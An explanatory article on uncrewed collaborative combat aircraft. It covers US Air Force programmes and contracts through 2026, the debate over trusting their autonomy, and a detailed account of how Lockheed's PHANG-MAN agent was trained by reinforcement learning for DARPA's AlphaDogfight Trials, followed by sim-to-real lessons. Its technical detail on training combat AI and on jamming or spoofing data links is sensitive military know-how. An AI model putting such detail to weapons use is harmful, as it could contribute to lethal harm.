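# Trusted autonomy in combat aircraft: machine learning, sensor fusion and secure communications

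## What autonomous combat aircraft do and what it means to trust them

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that fights alongside crewed fighters and carries out general orders by itself. The term is the US Air Force's, and its programme supplies most of the public evidence on the subject. A pilot in a nearby fighter gives the jet a task, and software on board works out how to turn, use the sensors and approach the target. With older military drones such as the MQ-9 Reaper, a crew on the ground controls the aircraft over a satellite link. The Air Force calls its new jets semi-autonomous because a person still chooses their tasks. According to Air Force Times, it wants them for strikes, reconnaissance, electronic warfare (attacks on the enemy's radars and radios) and decoy work that draws fire away from crewed aircraft.

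Autonomous combat aircraft are attractive largely because they could enlarge the fleet for less money. The Air Force's fleet has shrunk since the 1990s, partly because aircraft cost so much to develop, buy and operate, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. Air Force officials have estimated that a CCA might cost about a third as much as a crewed fighter. It also has no crew to be killed or captured. *Ready, Fire, Aim* (Browne, Harp and colleagues, summer 2025), an article in the Air Force journal *Æther*, summarizes the other arguments well, although the four Air Force officers who wrote it think the current plan is a mistake. Commanders could send cheap aircraft into places where they expect losses. Every copy of the software would be equally skilled, and a new skill could be copied across the fleet instead of taught through years of training. The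 software might even find tactics that no human pilot has thought of.

Asia Times cites two critics, Allen and Goldston, who say that the target price per aircraft has risen from an initial $3 million to between $25 million and $30 million. That is still far cheaper than an F-35, but a commander would think harder about risking a $25 million aircraft than a $3 million one.

### One order, step by step

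Suppose a fighter pilot sees a contact on the display and orders a CCA to "intercept that aircraft". Many details of what happens next are secret and vary between designs, but the general sequence is well understood.

The order travels over a data link, a radio connection that carries orders, tracks and status between aircraft or to the ground. An enemy can jam the link by drowning the signal in noise, so that the order may never arrive. An enemy can also spoof the link with a false signal that imitates the real one. If that succeeds, the aircraft receives an order the pilot never gave. Radar and satellite navigation can also be jammed or spoofed.

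The CCA must then match the words "that aircraft" to a track in its own data, which is a running estimate of one object's position, velocity and identity, with its uncertainty. Tracks come from sensors with different strengths. Radar measures distance well, but an enemy can detect its transmissions. Infrared search and track (IRST) is a passive sensor that finds aircraft by their heat and measures direction well but distance poorly. Sensor fusion combines the measurements from several sensors or aircraft into one set of tracks. When fusion goes wrong, one aircraft may appear as two, or two as one, or the fighter and the CCA may attach the same label to different objects. Every later step relies on the tracks, so an error here can send the CCA towards the wrong aircraft even if it flies the intercept perfectly.

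The next part is mission autonomy, the software that turns the order into manoeuvres, sensor use and requests to fire. It has to choose a path to the target, whether and when to switch on the radar, and a position from which a missile could reach the target. Some of this software may be hand-written code, and some may be a policy, a function that maps what an agent observes to what it does next. In current research the policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers that training tunes until the outputs are useful. One way to train it is reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The reward might add points for reaching a firing position and subtract them for hitting the ground.

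Outsiders often cannot tell which of these methods a given aircraft uses. When an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight in October 2026, the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or any details of the autonomy software (Airforce Technology, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*).

Mission autonomy passes a desired path to flight autonomy, the software that moves the control surfaces to keep the aircraft stable and fly that path, including take-off and landing. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force unit that experiments with CCAs, calls mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat". The article describes flight autonomy as handling basic operations and safety. Designers can add runtime assurance, a simpler, trusted monitor that overrides or adjusts a complex controller before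 it breaks a safety limit, for instance by pulling the aircraft up before it hits the ground.

When the CCA is in position, mission autonomy sends a request over the data link for permission to fire, and a person approves or refuses. Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, which is looser than requiring a person to approve each shot. The working assumption for the first CCAs, though, is tethered operation, in which the aircraft depends on a live link to a human controller nearby. If the link fails between the request and the answer, the intercept stalls.

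### One company's software on another's aircraft

Separate contracts cover mission autonomy and flight autonomy. Mission software carries out tactics, which have to change whenever the enemy's do. Flight software changes slowly, because engineers must show after each change that the aircraft is still safe to fly. If a single program did both jobs, engineers would have to repeat that work for each new tactic, and only the company that wrote the program could make the change.

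The Air Force's remedy is the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard that defines the interface between mission software and the aircraft. Software that follows the standard should run on any aircraft that also follows it. *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (Smith, 2026) reports that the service made the technical documents available to industry in July 2026. Under a buying strategy it calls "Mission Autonomy Sold Separately", the Air Force aims to update mission software without affecting airworthiness and to avoid the multiyear redesigns that closed, proprietary systems require.

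The first public demonstrations took place in February 2026, on both of the Air Force's prototypes. General Atomics flew its YFQ-42A with Sidekick, a mission-autonomy program from Collins Aerospace. Taylor reports in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* that the crew switched on the autonomy mode from a console on the ground, and that a human operator sent mission-level commands to the aircraft during a flight of more than four hours. General Atomics says the aircraft followed the commands accurately.

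Anduril's flight on 24 February was the more demanding test of the interface. Its YFQ-44A took off and flew itself to a designated point, where Shield AI's Hivemind program took over and worked through test cards (scripted tasks with set conditions). Without landing, the aircraft then switched to Anduril's program, Lattice for Mission Autonomy, which completed the same tasks before the flight home. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter purchases, presented the switch as proof that the service can change software quickly. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, he says the service is "not locked into a single solution or a single vendor".

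These flights are decent evidence for that claim, because three mission programs from three companies ran on two airframes, and one airframe changed programs in flight. They are little evidence of how well any of the programs would fight, since the tasks were scripted and neither the companies nor the Air Force published scores. The separation also offers only limited protection. Flight autonomy can block a turn that would break the wing, but it would not block a safely flown intercept of the wrong aircraft. An update to the mission software may leave the evidence for airworthiness valid but make the evidence about tactical behaviour out of date.

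### The programmes in late 2026

The Air Force narrowed its competition for the first batch of CCAs, Increment 1, to two companies in April 2024. General Atomics built the YFQ-42A, which first flew in August 2025 and is now named Vengeance (earlier reports call it Dark Merlin). Anduril built the YFQ-44A Fury. On 17 June 2026 both companies won contracts for final development and production. The Air Force had reopened the bidding to Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman before choosing them, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026). The Y in the designations marks a prototype, so the production aircraft will be the FQ-42A and FQ-44A, though many later reports keep the old names.

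The contracts cover the first three lots. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that the exact price is classified, but Helfrich said it was at or below the goal of a third of the price of an F-35, or roughly $30 million. He also said the April crash of a YFQ-42A, which stopped that type's test flights for about six weeks, did not affect the choice of two firms.

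The U.S. Air Force is buying software separately. *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* lists six companies that may sell the service mission autonomy software over the next six years. Three of them, Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, received money for a first six-month round of competitive development. A second round follows, and the Air Force plans to choose one main supplier for Increment 1 by summer 2027. Under unusual licence terms, it will pay the whole fee only if the software delivers the combat capability operators say they need.

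The planned number of aircraft has grown during 2026. In March, officials were reconsidering the earlier figure of 100 by 2029, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward 'Scale'*. The figure in the June contracts was more than 150 by the end of the decade. Executive Gov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that by October the goal was 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032, as part of an eventual fleet of about 1,000. For fiscal 2027, the service has asked Congress for $996.5 million to buy CCAs and $150 million in advance funding for 2028. General Atomics has already begun production, partly with its own money.

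Flight testing has moved quickly too. The YFQ-44A fired a missile in July 2026. Trevithick (2026) reported in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* that the General Atomics jet was flying with crewed Air Force fighters in September. In November it became the first CCA to launch an air-to-air missile from an internal weapons bay, firing an AIM-120, the standard American radar-guided missile, over the Mojave Desert. Carrying missiles internally makes the aircraft harder to detect on radar, whereas the YFQ-44A carries them externally. Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons* that the target in the November test was digital, so the test mainly assessed whether the aircraft can carry and release the weapon safely and gave almost no evidence of whether it can find a real opponent. Both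 types were due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026).

The June production contracts do not cover a third American aircraft, Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A Talon Blue. *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that it had flown by 3 October, and the company hopes to sell it to the Air Force in a later round. *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026) calls an early flight "fully autonomous", although the Air Force classes the aircraft as semi-autonomous. The phrase presumably means that nobody steered the aircraft remotely, and it should not be read as a claim about combat.

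Less public information is available about programmes outside the United States. General Atomics plans to build variants of its jet in Germany, and in April 2026 the Dutch defence ministry formalised a partnership with the US Air Force to acquire prototype CCAs. Other European programmes are beginning to put mission software on their own prototypes, according to Shephard Media's *AI mission-autonomy software integration and partnerships see progress across CCA efforts*. Boeing developed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat in Australia, and American crews took the F-15EX fighter to Japan in summer 2026 to test teaming with the Ghost Bat. The Turkish drone maker Baykar has flown its jet-powered Kızılelma since December 2022 and announced in late 2025 that the aircraft had shot down a target drone with a radar-guided missile. China showed several uncrewed combat jets at its military parade in Beijing in September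 2025, which suggests that the government wants such aircraft but reveals little about what their software can do.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Contracts and test flights do not establish whether a pilot should rely on one of these aircraft. Trustworthiness is how reliably a system does what it should under stated conditions, which engineers can try to measure. Trust is a person's reliance on the system. A pilot may trust a poor system because it has happened to perform well so far, or distrust a good one because of a single odd turn in training. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches the system's trustworthiness.

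A pilot who relies too much on a CCA may approve a shot at a wrongly identified aircraft, or leave a flank to a jet that has lost its target. One who relies too little will watch the CCA constantly and have less attention left for flying and fighting. If pilots across an air force did this, the hundreds of CCAs it had bought would add to their workload.

The definition includes "under stated conditions" because an aircraft's reliability can vary with the task and the circumstances, so a single level of trust may not suit everything it does. In an invented example, a CCA might hold formation correctly on 999 flights in 1,000 but identify distant aircraft correctly only eight times in ten under heavy jamming. A well-calibrated pilot would let the aircraft keep formation without intervening but question every identification made under jamming. To do so, the pilot would need to know both figures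 and notice when the conditions had changed.

The problem is worse because each order depends on a chain of functions. Suppose that an intercept takes six steps, that each succeeds 95 percent of the time, and that failures are independent. The whole intercept then succeeds with probability 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent. Real failures would probably cluster, because one strong jammer can degrade the radar, the navigation and the data link at once. Clustering can raise the average success rate over many flights above 74 percent while the rate for jammed flights is far lower. Test results from flights without jamming would then mislead readers, even if every number were correct.

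### Why combat is harder than driving

Browne and his co-authors rely heavily on a comparison with civil automation. They write that the car industry has spent more than $100 billion on self-driving technology since 2010, more than all current and projected military spending on AI. The industry had mapped streets, traffic rules and millions of hours of training data, but its products still struggled with bad weather, unusual events and unpredictable people. Air combat offers far less data and an opponent who, they write, "consents to few rules".

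The most important difference between a self-driving car and a combat aircraft is that the aircraft has an enemy who studies its sensors and adapts. Enemy crews switch off their own transmitters to hide, send false signals that look like aircraft on radar, and change tactics once they see which ones fail. The machine's failure rate can rise above what was measured before the war as the enemy looks for conditions in which it fails. Browne and colleagues argue that computer victories in chess and Go are weak evidence that machines can be trusted in air combat, because those programs had complete or nearly complete information about the board and the rules fixed the possible moves in advance.

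The driving analogy also relies on the article's claim that companies such as Waymo "have yet to successfully deploy fully autonomous vehicles". That was doubtful when the article appeared, because Waymo had been carrying paying passengers in parts of Phoenix with nobody at the wheel since 2020. The analogy still supports the narrower point that driverless service came later than its promoters promised, at great expense, and in places the company had mapped carefully. An air force will not be able to map enemy airspace as carefully before a war.

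### The central disagreement

The American programme's leaders expect trust to grow through staged testing. The CCA starts with simple tasks close to a human controller, operators report what works, vendors revise the software, and the tasks become harder. "We must test often, learn fast", Gen. Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, said after the F-22 flight. Helfrich has described the software delivered on the first day as only the first step. On this view, even modest autonomy is worth having early because additional aircraft put more sensors and missiles in the sky.

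Browne and colleagues reject that picture. They argue that three problems make combat autonomy "fantastical in the near-term": machines perceive poorly even in familiar surroundings, nobody can collect the right training data before a war begins, and an adversary can defeat learned systems with simple tricks. They call these problems "closer to insurmountable barriers than mere technical hurdles" and think each makes the others worse. They therefore object to staged adoption, which helps when a technology is immature and improving along a known path. If the software cannot make sense of a confused and deceptive situation, they argue, putting it on more aircraft multiplies the confusion. Extra cameras alone likewise do not make a self-driving car better. Keeping a human nearby, in their view, gives up the independence that was the original reason for building the aircraft.

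They describe themselves as test pilots with thousands of hours between them in stealth fighters and remotely piloted aircraft, which gives their argument some weight. But the article is inconsistent about how permanent the barriers are. Some passages present them as inherent limits of the technology and others as a near-term problem, and the article recommends continued research that might yet find good uses for autonomy in combat. The near-term reading is easier to defend and to test, but the milestones of 2026 do not yet test it. A digital target, a set of test cards and simulated combat tasks show steady progress in integration, but none of them included an opponent trying to hide or deceive.

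Both sides want realistic trials and a large say for the pilots who will use the aircraft, so they agree more on testing than their language suggests. They disagree about when to buy. Browne and his co-authors would keep tactical autonomy in research and testing until it had shown real value in combat conditions, buy only enough early CCAs for experiments, and keep spending on data links, long-range weapons and crewed fighters as a hedge. The Air Force, by contrast, has signed production contracts for the airframes a year before it plans to choose the main software that will fly them in combat.

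## How reinforcement learning produces a dogfighting pilot

The best-documented learned policy for air combat is PHANG-MAN, a program that Lockheed Martin wrote to fly a simulated F-16 in dogfights, the close-range turning fights in which each pilot tries to aim a gun at the other. It competed in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in 2019 and 2020. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) gives PHANG-MAN's reward functions, network sizes and training schedule, and explains why it lost the final. Companies release far less about the mission autonomy on today's CCAs.

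DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials to earn the respect of fighter pilots before a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution, tried to build their trust in dogfighting software on real aircraft. Eight teams, from a four-person firm to large defence contractors, had less than a year to produce an agent (the program that observes and acts), according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). Dogfighting suited this purpose because pilots must master it before harder missions. It also suits reinforcement learning. Tim Grayson, head of the DARPA office responsible, called it "a closed-world problem that an AI algorithm can learn really well" in Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*.

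### The simulated fight

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the arena on JSBSim, an open-source program that computes how an aircraft moves and rotates in response to its controls. Fifty times per simulated second, the simulator gave each agent its own aircraft's position, speed, acceleration, orientation and thrust, among other data. It also gave the agent the opponent's exact position, velocity and orientation, even when the opponent was directly behind it.

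The agent output four numbers, one each for aileron (roll), elevator (pitch), rudder (yaw) and throttle. On an F-16 these are closer to requests than to direct commands. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) explains that the airframe is deliberately unstable for agility, and that a flight control computer moves the surfaces to keep it flyable. PHANG-MAN therefore chose the tactics and made the pilot's control inputs, while conventional software stabilised the aircraft.

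An aircraft lost health automatically, without its opponent pulling a trigger, whenever it was inside a narrow cone extending from the opponent's nose. A fight ended when one side's health reached zero. An aircraft also lost if it went below 1,000 feet, the "hard deck" that stood in for the ground. A fight still undecided after 300 seconds was a draw.

### Reward and entropy

PHANG-MAN learned by soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that looks for the policy π that maximises

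Σₜ E[ rₜ + α · H(π(· | sₜ)) ]

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, rₜ is the reward for that step, and E is the average over the fights that the policy would produce. The expected reward term favours actions that have earned high rewards. H is the policy's entropy, the average of −log π(a | s) over its actions a, which is high when the policy spreads its choices widely and low when it nearly always does the same thing. Adding entropy to the objective rewards the policy for remaining somewhat random, so that training keeps trying alternatives and does not settle on the first manoeuvre that works. The number α sets how much weight entropy gets relative to reward.

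Suppose a left turn will bring 1.0 in future reward and a right turn 0.9. The best policy under this objective chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(value/α). With α = 0.1, it turns left 73 percent of the time and keeps trying the right turn, while with α = 0.01 it almost always turns left.

The "actor" in the algorithm's name is the policy network. The "critic" is a separate network that estimates how much future reward, including the entropy bonus, an action will bring. After each step, training moves the critic's estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next situation, and it moves the actor towards actions with high estimated value. The algorithm stores past steps, five million of them here, and reuses them many times, which is useful when the simulator is slow, as this one was.

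Future rewards count for less than immediate ones. Pope and colleagues multiplied them by 0.99 for each step of delay, so at 50 steps a second, a reward ten seconds away keeps only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7 percent, of its value. Training this way barely encourages a policy to prepare for anything that far ahead unless the preparation itself earns a reward.

### Shaping the reward

The contest's reward depended on damage, which required pointing the jet's nose within a degree of the opponent. An untrained agent moving its controls at random hardly ever does this. Engineers call such a reward sparse, and an agent that never receives it may never start learning. The Lockheed team therefore used reward shaping, which adds smaller, more frequent rewards for behaviour that experts think leads to success.

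One of its eight shaped rewards scored relative position:

r = (θ − 2) · S(φ) − θ + 1

The angle θ runs from 0, when the agent's nose points straight at the opponent, to 1, when it points directly away. The angle φ is 0 when the agent is directly behind the opponent's tail and 1 when it is directly in front of the opponent's nose. S is a smooth switch that rises from about 0 to about 1 as φ passes one half. When the agent is behind the opponent, the formula therefore reduces to 1 − θ, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the agent points straight at the opponent. When the agent is in front, the formula gives about −1 wherever the agent's nose points. Meeting head-on therefore scores as badly as having an enemy on one's tail, which is roughly what flying instructors teach.

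A different reward term penalised low flying. It was nearly zero at 1,400 feet, −2 at 1,300 and almost −4 at 1,200, so the penalty took effect well before an agent reached the hard deck.

DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) warn in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, the organisers' account, that shaped rewards often encourage unintended behaviour and limit what an agent can discover, because the developer has already specified part of the answer. The laboratory's own agents relied on curriculum learning, in which an agent starts with an easy version of the task and moves to a harder one once it wins often enough. They also used self-play against stored earlier versions of themselves. Lockheed combined shaping with both techniques. Its agent, PHANG-MAN, began against easy scripted opponents and later faced thirty different opponents as well as itself, meeting the difficult ones more often.

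The team's test records suggest that the shaping helped. Each version of PHANG-MAN flew 100 fights against each of three opponents: an early version of PHANG-MAN and two of the simpler policies from which the team assembled it. The team chose these three because they resembled earlier versions of rival agents. The version used in the final had 134 more wins than losses over the 300 fights. A later version, whose top-level reward no longer included terms for pointing angle and altitude, had 91 more. Some of that gap may be noise, since two otherwise identical versions with five and six days of training scored 116 and 134.

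### Three specialists and a selector

PHANG-MAN was a hierarchy of policies. At the lower level, three networks had each learned to fly the whole fight, with different rewards and starting positions. The "control zone" policy used the relative-position reward above and maneuvered for a position behind the opponent from which it could not be dislodged. For the two "shooter" policies, the team replaced that reward with a simple penalty for pointing away from the enemy, so they learned to attack from any side, including head-on. The aggressive shooter received a larger reward for close shots, which do more damage but leave it open to a counter-move. The conservative shooter received the same reward for shots at any range and avoided enemy fire at all distances.

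Ten times a second, a policy selector chose which of the three specialists would fly the next five steps, based on the state of the fight. The team froze the specialists before training the selector, because it would have been harder for the selector to learn which one to choose while their behavior was still changing. Freezing also let the team add or replace a specialist without rebuilding the others. The selector used the same 0.99 discount per step as the specialists but made decisions a fifth as often, so a reward ten seconds away kept 37 percent of its value. It could therefore take account of rewards much further ahead than the specialists could. Pope and colleagues do not present this as an advantage of the hierarchy, but it follows from their settings.

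The selector did at least as well against every opponent as the best specialist alone. In the test fights, the version of the selector that went to the final beat the conservative shooter 62–26 and the aggressive shooter 65–16, with the remaining fights drawn.

Training took up to a month for a specialist and up to a week for a selector. The engineers also found that identical networks with identical inputs gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different graphics processors. These differences fed back into the simulation 50 times a second and sometimes turned a win into a loss, which matters for anyone who must certify such software. To remedy this, the team cut the inputs to six decimal places and the outputs to two.

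### What the scoring rule rewarded

The cone was 2 degrees wide, so the attacker had to keep its nose within 1 degree of the target. An opponent inside the cone and 500 to 3,000 feet away lost health at a rate of (3000 − d)/2500 per second, where d was its distance in feet. Outside those limits it lost no health.

| Distance (feet) | Damage per second | Width of the cone (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 | 17 |
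| 1,000 | 0.8 | 35 |
| 2,000 | 0.4 | 70 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 105 |

One second on target at 1,000 feet therefore did as much damage as two seconds at 2,000 feet. The classic way to deal that damage is to get behind the opponent and stay there, which takes time and skill. Under this rule, an agent could deal it faster by attacking head-on. Two F-16s flying straight at each other at 600 feet per second each close at 1,200 feet per second, and cross the scoring band from 3,000 to 500 feet in about two seconds. An agent that stays on target throughout deals 1.04 units of damage, as much as 2.6 seconds of perfect aim from behind at 2,000 feet, without first having to out-turn its opponent.

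The opponent can do the same. Both aircraft are at the same distance, so they inflict damage at the same rate, and whichever keeps its nose in the cone for longer wins. At a steady closing speed, an agent that breaks off early, at 800 feet, gives up the last 12 percent of the pass but 23 percent of the available damage.

The rule therefore rewarded precise aim and a willingness to fly at the enemy until the last moment. It ignored much of what a real pilot would have to consider. There were no missiles, so flying straight towards an armed opponent from several miles away carried no risk. The simulator tracked fuel, but the score did not reward saving it. Most importantly, an aircraft that won with almost no health left scored the same as an undamaged one, although in a war the damaged aircraft might well not get home.

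### The final

In the semi-finals on 20 August 2020, PHANG-MAN beat PhysicsAI 13–2 over 20 fights, while an agent from Heron Systems, a small company, beat Aurora Flight Sciences 17–2. Heron's agent then beat PHANG-MAN 16–4 in the final. In a separate match, PHANG-MAN beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course 5–0. It shot from head-on and from the side, and exploited the pilot's mistakes.

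Heron's match made the headlines. Its agent, Falco, also won 5–0, against a weapons-school graduate with the call sign Banger who had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. Most of the fights ended quickly, with kills as the aircraft first met. "Standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working," Banger said between rounds, as Fortune (2020) reported. In the last fight he manoeuvred aggressively and took the fight down towards the hard deck, and he lasted longer but still lost. Going low was a sensible guess, because Heron's early agents had hit the deck in almost half of their defensive situations.

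Heron used model-free reinforcement learning, so Falco learned which actions earned rewards without also learning to predict how the fight would develop. It trained for about five weeks against a league of 102 agents with different rewards, networks and ways of controlling the aircraft, to prepare it for varied opponents. Aviation Week reports at least four billion training examples and, elsewhere, billions of dogfights. It also says Falco had the equivalent of 30 years' flying experience, which is less than a billion seconds, so the examples were presumably moments within fights.

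Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, credits the result partly to smoothness. Falco changed its controls about ten times a second, compared with 50 times for Lockheed's PHANG-MAN. Bell says the slower rate required Falco to know its path for the next three seconds, which kept its nose steadier. He says that during head-on passes, PHANG-MAN's nose would slip out of the cone for fractions of a second while Falco's stayed inside.

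Pope and colleagues explain the loss differently. PHANG-MAN scored 7 percent more shots than Falco, but from further away, so each did less damage. It tended to break off inside 800 feet to get a better position for the next exchange, while Falco kept attacking. They suspect a shortcut in training was to blame. With normal health, fights often ended so soon after the first hit that the shooters had little to learn from, so the team had given both aircraft ten times as much. This rewarded surviving the first exchange and preparing for the next, but in the final there was usually only one. PHANG-MAN also had no data on its opponent's remaining health, so it abandoned attacks it had nearly won.

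This explanation fits the scoring rule well, but it was made after the fact, and the team did not report testing it by retraining the agent with normal health. When PHANG-MAN survived the opening pass, it usually gained the better position. A contest that valued survival or banned head-on shots might have reversed the two agents' ranking.

### What the victories can show

Both 5–0 scores are good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce excellent close-range manoeuvring. In November 2019 the agents were struggling to fly at all, and nine months later two of them beat highly trained pilots in a simulation with realistic flight physics. The pilots could adapt during the matches, while the agents could not learn. But five fights are a small sample. If the fights were independent, each 5–0 score shows with 95 percent confidence only that the agent's true win rate against that pilot, under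 those rules, was above about 55 percent.

The conditions also favoured the machine. The pilot sat in a chair wearing a virtual-reality headset, which is not how fighter pilots normally train, according to GTRI, the Georgia Tech research institute that entered one of the other agents. He did not, however, have to endure the acceleration of hard turns, which would have handicapped him further. In training, pilots must stay at least 500 feet from each other and may not take gunshots from nearly head-on, but the simulator enforced neither rule. Banger said those rules build habits that an agent without them can exploit. He also thought the agent's habit of taking nearly head-on shots might be useful. In real combat, he said, he would "love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot".

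Perfect information is a more serious limit than any of these. Falco's great advantage was its aim, and at 1,000 feet an error of about 17 feet in the opponent's position, roughly a third of an F-16's length, is enough to move the aim from the centre of the cone to its edge. The trials did not measure how much of this advantage would remain with realistic sensors, because nobody added noise to the data. DeMay and colleagues list the perfect state information among the contest's "unrealistic characteristics". In DARPA's later flights with a real F-16, Search writes, the agent still received the adversary's state directly instead of working it out from sensors. The trials also did not cover fights beyond visual range, where finding and identifying the opponent is much of the problem.

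### Newer learning methods

Lockheed's two-level design has held up better than its learning algorithm, soft actor-critic. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) keeps the structure, with a "commander" policy that chooses among policies for attacking, engaging and defending. It compares three algorithms for learning the lower-level skills, and soft actor-critic did worse than both PPO (proximal policy optimization) and a recent variant, SPO (simple policy optimization). PPO and SPO learn only from fights flown by the current policy and limit how far each update can change it.

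The paper suggests that soft actor-critic suffered because its stored experience came from opponents that had since changed. That explanation does not fit the experiment very well, since the comparison used the easiest stage of training, where the opponent followed a fixed script. The paper's other suggestion, that PPO and SPO exploit shaped rewards more directly, seems more plausible.

The entropy term may be part of the problem. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example in which soft actor-critic settles on the wrong action while PPO finds the right one. Suppose one action leads to a situation worth 1.0 that demands a single precise response, and another leads to a situation worth 0.8 in which many responses are nearly as good. If the freedom to vary those responses earns an entropy bonus of 0.3, the worse situation scores 1.1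 and appears better. Holding a gun within one degree of a target leaves little room for variation, so a dogfighting agent could plausibly learn to avoid it. It is unclear whether PHANG-MAN did, because Lockheed published no comparison with PPO.

In simulations by Selmonaj and colleagues, hierarchical agents won 90 percent of three-against-three fights and 83 percent of ten-against-ten fights. An agent that had to learn everything in a single policy won none, but it also lacked the staged training and varied opponents that the others received, so the hierarchy alone can't explain the difference. The simulated gun was also far more forgiving than AlphaDogfight's. It reached 3.5 kilometres, nearly four times as far, over an angle of 8 degrees, and had an 80 percent chance of destroying its target at every simulation step, so an agent could win with much less precise aim than Falco's. Other work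 on teams includes Li, Liu and Gao's *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) and *DRG-MAPPO* (2026), which gives the aircraft roles that can change during the fight.

The same Swiss group has linked its agents to VR-Forces, a simulator that defence organisations use, so that people can fly with or against them from a cockpit. The group hopes to collect pilots' feedback and train future agents partly by imitation, but *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) reports no results against human pilots.

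In some newer work, the agent must also decide when to use a weapon, a choice that AlphaDogfight removed. *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (Jung, Son and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated F-16 agent that has to ration its weapons and defensive systems. Firing is a yes-or-no decision while steering is continuous, and the two depend on each other because a pilot who has just released a missile has to fly differently. The agent first decides whether to use a resource. It then combines that decision with the recent course of the fight and matches the result to the nearest entry in a learned "codebook" of tactical situations, and that entry guides its steering.

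Training builds the codebook by rewarding the network for distinguishing the manoeuvre that followed a given decision from manoeuvres taken from other moments or other fights. This is meant to let the same decision lead to several good manoeuvres, whereas ordinary methods tend to settle on one. Jung and colleagues report that the agent consistently beat standard methods for mixing the two kinds of action, both in air combat and in a maze with a limited supply of boosts and wall-breaking moves.

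## Moving learned pilots from simulation to real aircraft and longer ranges

PHANG-MAN and Falco fought only in a simulator. A policy usually performs worse when it is moved from a simulator to a real aircraft, a loss engineers call the sim-to-real gap. It is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained and those in which it is used. Every simulator contains assumptions about the airframe, controls, sensors and opponent, and training fits the policy to the wrong assumptions as well as the right ones.

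Air forces have published few measurements of the gap between simulation and real flight for fighters, so the most detailed recent figures come from a much smaller aircraft. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes a neural network trained in the Netherlands to fly a 2.9-kilogram propeller aircraft into other drones, tracking them through a single camera. The team wants a cheap defence against Shahed-type attack drones. A CCA is far heavier and faster, but its developers face the same kinds of error, and the paper reports the team's mistakes as well as its hits.

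### How a simulator misleads a policy

The most obvious cause of the gap is inaccurate aerodynamics in the simulator. A simulator computes the forces on an aircraft from coefficients, such as how quickly lift grows with the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). The interceptor team estimated its coefficients from three flights. On the first, it used the autopilot's estimate of the angle of attack and obtained a lift slope of 1.34. On the other two, it measured the angle with a small vane and obtained 3.11 and 2.85. A policy trained with the first figure would have been flying an aircraft whose lift responded more than twice as strongly as in the simulator, and would probably have overshot its turns. An F-16's flight control computer would compensate for some errors of this kind, but the interceptor's network moved the control surfaces directly.

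Real controls also take time to move. The team's simulator gave each control surface a lag, in which δ is its position and τ a time constant:

dδ/dt = (δ_commanded − δ) / τ

With τ = 0.05 seconds, a control surface has made about a third of its movement when the network issues its next command 0.02 seconds later. The throttle is much slower, with τ = 0.4 seconds. A policy trained without these lags would add more input when its first command seemed to have little effect, and the aircraft would overshoot.

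Slow data have a similar effect. The network trained on 40 to 50 updates a second, but on earlier test flights the onboard software supplied only 10 to 20. An aircraft rolling at 115 degrees per second rotates 2.3 degrees between updates at 50 a second and 11.5 degrees at 10 a second, so a command suited to the shorter interval could stay in force five times as long as it should. Van Hamersveld and colleagues call matching the two rates one of their key insights. However, they were fixing other problems at the time and did not compare success rates before and after the change, so how much it helped is unknown.

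An input can also leave its training range for reasons unrelated to physics. The network originally took the time since the start of the engagement as an input. On the aircraft, the program ran continuously while the pilot switched its control of the aircraft on and off, so this value grew far beyond its training range and the policy behaved unpredictably. The team removed the input, which had not improved the policy's decisions.

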